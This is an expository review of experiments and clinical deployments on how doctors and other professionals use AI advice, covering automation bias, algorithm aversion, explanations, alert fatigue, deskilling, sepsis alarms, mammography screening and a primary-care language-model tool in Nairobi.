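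The ratio can also be reversed. If the doctor's mistaken overrides leave patients with sepsis untreated, and the AI's errors mostly give antibiotics to people who would have recovered anyway, the tolerable *f* shrinks to a fraction of a percent. So to decide whether review is worthwhile, a hospital needs to know which errors people catch and which they introduce, in addition to accuracy figures.

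Choosing how much weight to give each level of harm is itself a judgement. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of AI models stayed stable at nearby values, not because anybody had measured severe harm as 24 times worse than mild harm.

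### What the experiments show overall

"Better" can therefore mean better than the person alone, or better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Researchers call the second complementarity. (Baum and Laux use "complementary" to mean something else.) The doctor in the worked example does better with the AI than she does alone, but not better than the AI alone, which is the usual result.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of the older evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in under-the-loop support. The review reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard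 deviations. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average conceals a sharp split. When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks and shows both patterns:

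| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was 73% accurate in both tasks. To raise accuracy to 90% in the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors (63%), and more if they also overrode any correct answers. In the review task, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the two tasks well, since the AI's accuracy can't explain the difference in results.

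Organisations have most reason to use under-the-loop support, and let an AI settle most cases, when the AI is more accurate than their staff. However, human review has tended to reduce accuracy under those conditions. Human-AI combinations also did worse in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (pooled effect −0.27), than in tasks where they created something (+0.19, not clearly different from zero).

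These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, but the result still seems to hold for newer ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using a set of studies that hardly overlaps with the first. In 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Removing the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

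For the 2026 figures, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Any errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to overturn the result, which matches that of the earlier, manual review. But the experiments differed so much from each other that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, which happened in only three experiments in their earlier review. The comparison was exploratory, so it does not establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

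### Physicians with language models

The best-known medical example is the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 50 physicians (26 attendings and 24 residents) to work on written cases with conventional resources, either alone or together with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Raters who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

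Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Its estimated advantage over physicians without it was 16 points, but this was a secondary analysis with a wide confidence interval (2 to 30).

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test why the advantage disappeared. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, but others may have asked poor questions and never received the answers behind GPT-4's 92% score. An under-the-loop system, by contrast, shows the doctor its recommendation without being asked. The trial is therefore evidence that access to a good AI is not enough, but weaker evidence about how doctors treat a recommendation they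 are shown.

The result also doesn't hold for every kind of medical question. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares it with another trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case.

GPT-4 is now an old model. Wu and colleagues have since added a randomised trial of GPT-5.4 to their benchmark study. They ran the trial in April 2026 with 101 generalist physicians in the United States, who each wrote plans for six cases based on real requests for specialist advice. The physicians could use only conventional resources for two cases, had GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use whatever they liked for the last two. Each plan's score combined how much of the appropriate care it included with how much of the plan was appropriate.

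This time AI assistance improved the scores, but the assisted physicians still did worse than leading models working alone. When physicians used the AI, they exchanged only 1.8 messages with it per case on average, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it.

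So the physicians contributed actions that the AI had missed, rather than corrections of bad advice. In this calculation, the ideal physician accepts the AI's whole list and then adds to it. The result is encouraging for complementarity, but the score is hypothetical because nobody wrote the combined plans. It also compares those plans with GPT-5.4 as these physicians prompted it, and a better prompt might have produced more of the missing actions.

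All of these trials used written cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The results are still fairly consistent in showing that physicians perform better with newer models, but the models have also improved, and physicians using them still perform worse than the models alone.

### When the human and the AI rely on the same evidence

Advice can even make a person's decisions worse than they would have been without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions worsened their diagnoses in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions with their own information imperfectly.

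Amin and colleagues study one such imperfection, which they call correlation neglect. People treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it comes partly from facts they have already considered. Suppose a doctor thinks that 10% of patients like this one have sepsis, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then sees test results that are nine times as likely in patients with sepsis as in patients without it, which makes the odds even, or 50%. The AI has read the same results and also arrives at 50%. Its estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 50%. But if she counts it as a second, separate finding of the same strength, she multiplies the odds by nine again and ends up 90% sure.

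In their model, the benefit of advice is what the AI adds to the person's existing information, minus a penalty for using it badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger. What happens as the AI improves depends on how much of its information the person already has:

- With little overlap, advice helps from the start. The assisted human is better than either alone until the AI becomes good enough that it would do better without the human.
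- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the human worse. A stronger one produces complementarity, and a stronger one still would do better alone.
- With high overlap, the assisted human is never the best choice. The human should decide alone until the AI is better, and then the AI should.

Under correlation neglect, the AI eventually does better alone in all three. This result assumes that AI improves while people learn nothing about how to use it, so it is not a forecast. The model does account for whether the human has access to different information, which accuracy figures don't measure. In the sepsis case, rechecking the chart only repeats the AI's work, whereas asking the patient about allergies adds new information.

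### Do these measures fit real work?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of reliance assume the AI and the human are doing the same task. In a typical experiment, both diagnose the same image, and the human accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Clinicians at work often have a wider goal than the AI, and they use its output in ways that are neither acceptance nor rejection.

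A doctor might accept the sepsis diagnosis, for instance, but choose another antibiotic and order a further test. An experiment that records only whether she followed the recommendation would have to count this as either following or rejecting it. Sivaraman and colleagues also argue that wrong advice is not always harmful. A mistaken warning can lead a clinician to run a test or arrange an early follow-up that benefits the patient for some other reason. People may also use a system for purposes other than making the decision, such as using its explanations to justify a treatment to colleagues.

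They propose keeping the measures but making experiments more like clinical work, for example by asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, and by measuring progress towards the clinician's actual goals. They also warn against applying results from one role of AI to another, because an experiment with an AI that a physician consults may not predict the effects of one that sends alerts.

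This objection is weaker for under-the-loop support than for most clinical AI. If the recommendation settles most cases, the AI and the executor are in effect answering the same question, and whether the executor follows the answer matters a great deal. The objection is stronger when the recommendation has several parts, like the plans in Wu and colleagues' trial. The accuracy formula then has to be applied to each part separately, and it still leaves out anything the physician adds.

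A second problem, which is harder to avoid, is that Schemmer and colleagues' measures require the person to answer before seeing the advice. The sepsis doctor had not formed a view before the recommendation appeared. Making her form one for the measurement would give her a judgement to defend against the AI's, and executors usually have no such judgement. The physicians who kept 65% of their right answers when CORA was wrong had all committed to an answer first, so the figure may well be lower for doctors who see the recommendation first.

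## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

The sepsis doctor made two kinds of mistake when she signed the order. She ordered a drug that the AI wrongly recommended, which is an error of commission, and missed an allergy that the AI had not flagged, which is an error of omission. Experimenters measure the two separately because people can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding the other.

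### Commission and omission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. The aid announced whenever either event happened and displayed instructions. The experimenters warned the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

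Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

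On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but they estimated about 81% and 82%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Despite these errors, the aid improved the students' overall performance. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it, because they caught many routine events that the others missed. But someone who always obeyed the aid would have got 88 right, so the students who used it did less than one event better than that, even though they could also see accurate gauges.

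Professional pilots make errors of commission too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators they could check. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

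In a study of simulated flights with similar automation failures, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots sometimes "remembered" cues that had not been there. An executor who reports having checked a recommendation may therefore be sincere but wrong. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

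### Radiologists and a mistaken AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects people from wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

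| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still rated over half of those mammograms incorrectly. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

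These percentages probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, that no patient depended on the ratings, and that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so the gap includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and any help the radiologists got from right ones. There is separate evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

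AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, which found a different pattern in errors of omission. Ten professional mammogram readers first read the cases alone, then read them six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious regions. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. They also looked at these images slightly less closely when the AI had marked nothing suspicious.

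But the same readers resisted the AI's false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, they gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% without the AI. The experiment was small, and its designers deliberately filled it with difficult cases. Still, a hospital that monitored only how often its radiologists rejected false alarms would have concluded that these readers were using the AI well.

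### Seeing the answer first

People who see the recommendation first are likely to anchor on it, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays. When the radiologists had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings, they agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right.

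People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice follow less wrong advice, but they also reject more good advice. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM that draws lessons for AI from aviation, warns that users are unlikely to notice how the order affects them.

Anchoring can't fully explain poor judgement. In the Mars landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, every volunteer recorded a decision before seeing the AI's view of the trajectory, yet those who already knew the conditions still judged better. Similarly, a doctor who has to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but has only glanced at the chart, may avoid anchoring and still know too little to correct the AI.

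### Time pressure and the cost of checking

Being busy also contributes, though there is less evidence for this than one might expect. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. The students in the flight experiment had a competing joystick task that never stopped.

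Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without an AI. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it seemed to make their consequences worse.

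People may also accept wrong advice because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and a two-minute look through the chart would reveal half of its errors. A doctor would then need, on average, 100 checks to find one error, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, while agreeing takes a second each time. If she has eleven other patients, skipping the check could be reasonable.

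The calculation changes if checks are quick. At ten seconds each, 100 questions about allergies take 17 minutes. If they found errors at the same rate, it would be hard to justify leaving them out. But the sepsis doctor would have needed to know to ask about allergies, and nothing on her screen suggested it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. This might explain why the Nottingham readers resisted false alarms, since they could look at a marked region and decide for themselves. By contrast, *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesizes that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, though no study has yet tested this directly.

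### Do explanations help?

A good explanation should make the AI's answers easier to check, which would help people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. But an explanation can also just make the AI more persuasive, and then people will accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with deliberately biased models. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each judged whether patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The experimenters randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

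Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models with a systematic bias, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the problem.

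Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Jabbour and colleagues found these changes, in percentage points:

| AI shown to the clinician | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heatmaps showed evidence of a fault, but clinicians may not have known how to interpret them, or may not have expected a model to be biased at all.

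Explanations do not necessarily help when an AI performs well, either. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap-like explanation. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

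*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is more favourable, but its experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct. Any explanation that made people agree more often would have raised accuracy, even if it didn't help them recognise mistakes, so a convincing test has to include wrong advice too.

### Flawed advice from a language model

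Language models can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes an experiment in which physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. One group received the recommendations unmodified. For the other group, the experimenters had put serious errors into three of the six. About 70% of the participants used the recommendations.

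Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in gave the reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the group with some flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the errors may have lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared, assuming the groups did equally well on the other three cases.

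In this trial, 20 hours of AI training was not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice that they had chosen to read. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, and the physicians might have done even worse without it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show how the misled physicians would have done alone.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, calculated from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups received flawed advice, so the trial does not measure how much the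 errors lowered scores. But it suggests that physicians can make use of better information about a model's reliability.

### What experience and training protect against

The mammography results suggest that experience partly protects against errors of commission, but it may protect less against errors of omission. The Nottingham readers were professionals, yet they missed many more cancers when the AI flagged nothing. Among pilots, greater experience has sometimes been associated with more omission errors.

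People with less experience also have more to gain from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's list of possible diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased output from the model greatly reduced the gains. A hospital that gives an AI only to its junior doctors would therefore be giving it to those who benefit most but are least able to catch its mistakes.

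The content of training seems to matter. In a second flight experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared different instructions. Students taught that they *could* check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those taught that they *must* check it followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those taught specifically about errors of commission and omission, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. None of the training reduced errors of omission, and adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error. This is discouraging for hospitals that rely on a nurse to catch what the doctor missed.

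Doctors may follow wrong advice from an AI for many of the same reasons that they follow wrong advice from a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received incorrect advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject algorithms that would have helped them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this behavior its name. In one of the paper's tasks, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do, and could stake their bonus on a statistical model's predictions or on a human's. Participants who had first seen how accurate the model was were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. The paper found that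 people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Other experiments found the opposite. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less, which made them less accurate. The two results are easier to reconcile if people's reliance on an algorithm depends on whether they have seen it fail and how good they think their own judgement is. Doctors who use a system every day will see it fail, and many have good reason to be confident in their own judgement.

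Alert fatigue can also lead people to reject right advice, even if they don't dislike algorithms. When most warnings are unnecessary, people start dismissing them without reading them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that about 88% of the alerts from one widely used sepsis model were false. A doctor who ignored all of them would be right about seven times out of eight, but would also ignore the alerts for every patient the model had correctly identified.

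Prescribing software shows an alert when an order conflicts with something in the patient's record. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

A high override rate is not necessarily bad, however. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%, and assessed whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function at similar rates, 77.4% and 78.0%. In the sample, 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly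 dismissed about 6% of the allergy alerts and 69% of the kidney alerts.

Suppose the clerk in the sepsis case had typed the penicillin reaction into the allergy field, and the AI had still recommended the drug. The prescribing software would have shown the doctor an alert, but she would already have seen many like it and been right to dismiss most of them.

### How one person can do both

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answering questions about skin disease followed bad advice and rejected good advice at nearly the same rate, even though these errors can look like opposite character flaws, with some doctors gullible and others stubborn.

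One reason is that following wrong advice and rejecting right advice can each be the easiest thing to do. A doctor can sign a recommendation or dismiss an alert with one click, whereas investigating either takes time. A busy doctor could therefore accept nearly every drafted order and dismiss nearly every alert while having the same attitude to computers in both cases.

Whether people follow advice also depends on when it arrives. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe and may defend that decision, whereas an under-the-loop recommendation usually arrives before the person has decided. The veterinary radiologists' results fit this explanation, because making them commit to an answer reduced their agreement with both right and wrong advice.

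People also tend to judge advice by its source instead of by the case in front of them. A doctor may stop looking for mistakes after an AI has been right many times in a row, or reject a sound recommendation after seeing the AI make an absurd mistake. Even if her overall trust matched the system's average accuracy, she would still follow some wrong recommendations and reject some right ones.

### Losing the practice

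All of these experiments followed people for a few hours at most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, that the problem gets worse over time. Automation does the routine work, while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. According to a discussion of her paper in Communications of the ACM, even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. When they have to take over, they may not know what has been happening.

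People who supervise an automated system will also be out of practice. Skills fade without use, and supervisors have to use theirs in the situations the machine could not handle, which are likely to be harder than average. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors learned the job by doing it by hand, so the system depends on skills that their successors will never get the chance to learn.

Her argument needs some adjustment for under-the-loop support. The doctor acts in every case rather than watching a machine for hours, but her part is to sign, so she stops practising diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided, could therefore go unnoticed for as long as the AI keeps working.

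The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

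The study did not randomise anyone, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, for instance, or the season may have made a difference. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The endoscopists might instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and looked less carefully when it was off. That would be bad for their patients, but a few weeks without the AI might reverse it.

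The fall also has to be weighed against the AI's benefit. In a randomised trial of similar technology in 685 patients, endoscopists' detection rate was 54.8% with the AI and 40.4% without it. If the AI is nearly always available, patients could be better off overall even if unaided detection really did decline. This kind of AI only directs attention to part of an image. An under-the-loop system might cause more deskilling because it does much more of the reasoning, but nobody has shown this.

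Later research has not settled the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers studies up to August 2026, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose diagnostic skill after using AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), high school students had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. They solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than a control group, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without the AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. These students failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had, which is closer to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation.

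Older evidence from the follow-up to the 1970s Leeds trial points the other way: the doctors' own diagnoses improved while they had the abdominal pain program. But they had to examine each patient and record the findings before the computer could calculate anything, so they kept practising those skills.

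## What has happened in clinical practice?

Hospitals and clinics have also used several AI systems in ordinary care. The evidence from this use is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments, because staff can ignore the AI and patients differ between clinics, but it includes patient outcomes.

### Two sepsis alarms

Two well-studied real programs resemble the invented sepsis program, although neither chooses an antibiotic. The first came from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic's original model gave each hospital patient a risk score, updated it throughout the stay, and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

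Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the sepsis model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Patients had sepsis in 843 of those stays (12%), and the model missed sepsis in another 1,709. Doctors had already noticed many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, or about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

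Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a likely reason. When they used scores from the whole hospital stay, the Epic model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and was close to chance when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. An alert based on those signs partly repeats the doctor's own suspicion, so it is not a fully independent second opinion.

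Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. The company advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and made the score depend less on doctors' antibiotic orders. The 2021 figures therefore apply only to the earlier version. They also describe only the model's predictions, not what doctors did with the alerts.

The second alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), comes from Johns Hopkins University. When it flags a patient, a clinician opens a page showing the reasons and either confirms that sepsis is likely or dismisses the alert. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) reported in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* that clinicians in five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. The clinicians seem to have treated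 an alert as a reason to look at the patient, and they dismissed most of the alerts they evaluated.

In a companion paper, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

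This is encouraging, but every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it shows how quick responses compare with slow ones, not how hospitals with the system compare with those without it. Clinicians probably confirm an alert fastest when the case is clear and the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the company that licensed the system.

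An alarm is also harder to judge once a hospital has started using it. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out that a useful alarm can look as if it is getting worse, because when doctors respond to an alert and prevent the harm it predicted, the prediction appears to have been wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend first running a model silently, with its output hidden from staff, to measure its accuracy. But a silent trial can't show whether the alerts help anyone, so they prefer randomisation for testing that.

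### Mammography in Sweden

The best randomised evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI first scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and in the higher-risk examinations the AI also marked suspicious areas.

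The AI therefore decided only how many radiologists would look at each woman's images. For every woman, including those with the lowest scores, a radiologist looked at the images and decided whether to call her back for more tests. So the recall decision does not clearly fit the working definition of under-the-loop support.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. With the AI, they did 44% fewer readings and called back almost the same share of women unnecessarily (1.5%, compared with 1.4% without it).

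Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, so finding more of them doesn't prove that women benefit. A better test is how many cancers appear between one screening and the next, since these include cancers that radiologists missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI procedure was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it.

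In the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment, readers missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing. If the Swedish radiologists had been that much less careful with low-scoring images, each read by only one radiologist, more cancers should have appeared between screenings, but they didn't. The Nottingham researchers chose cancers that their AI had missed, and these may be rare enough in ordinary screening that the AI's help with other images outweighs the harm. The Swedish trial has not shown whether screening with AI reduces deaths from breast cancer.

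### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. In 2024, Penda added a button that officers could press for feedback from a language model. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

The next version, AI Consult, runs automatically. Whenever an officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks what the officer has written so far. It returns a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the officer can ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can change the plan or keep it as it is.

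So the officer has examined the patient and written down a decision before the AI comments on it. This is closer to QMR, the 1980s program that criticised a physician's own diagnosis, than to the sepsis case. But this system is the most thoroughly studied language model in everyday care, and it shows what clinicians do with advice they are free to reject.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the officers in each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind:

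| Type of error | Relative reduction | Errors avoided per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 8.8 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 |

The treatment figures imply that the raters found an error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. Either care was poor in both groups or the raters were strict. The raters also did not agree very well about what counted as an error. They judged care from the written record, so an officer who asked the same questions as before but wrote down more of the answers because of the AI's prompts would have looked like a better clinician.

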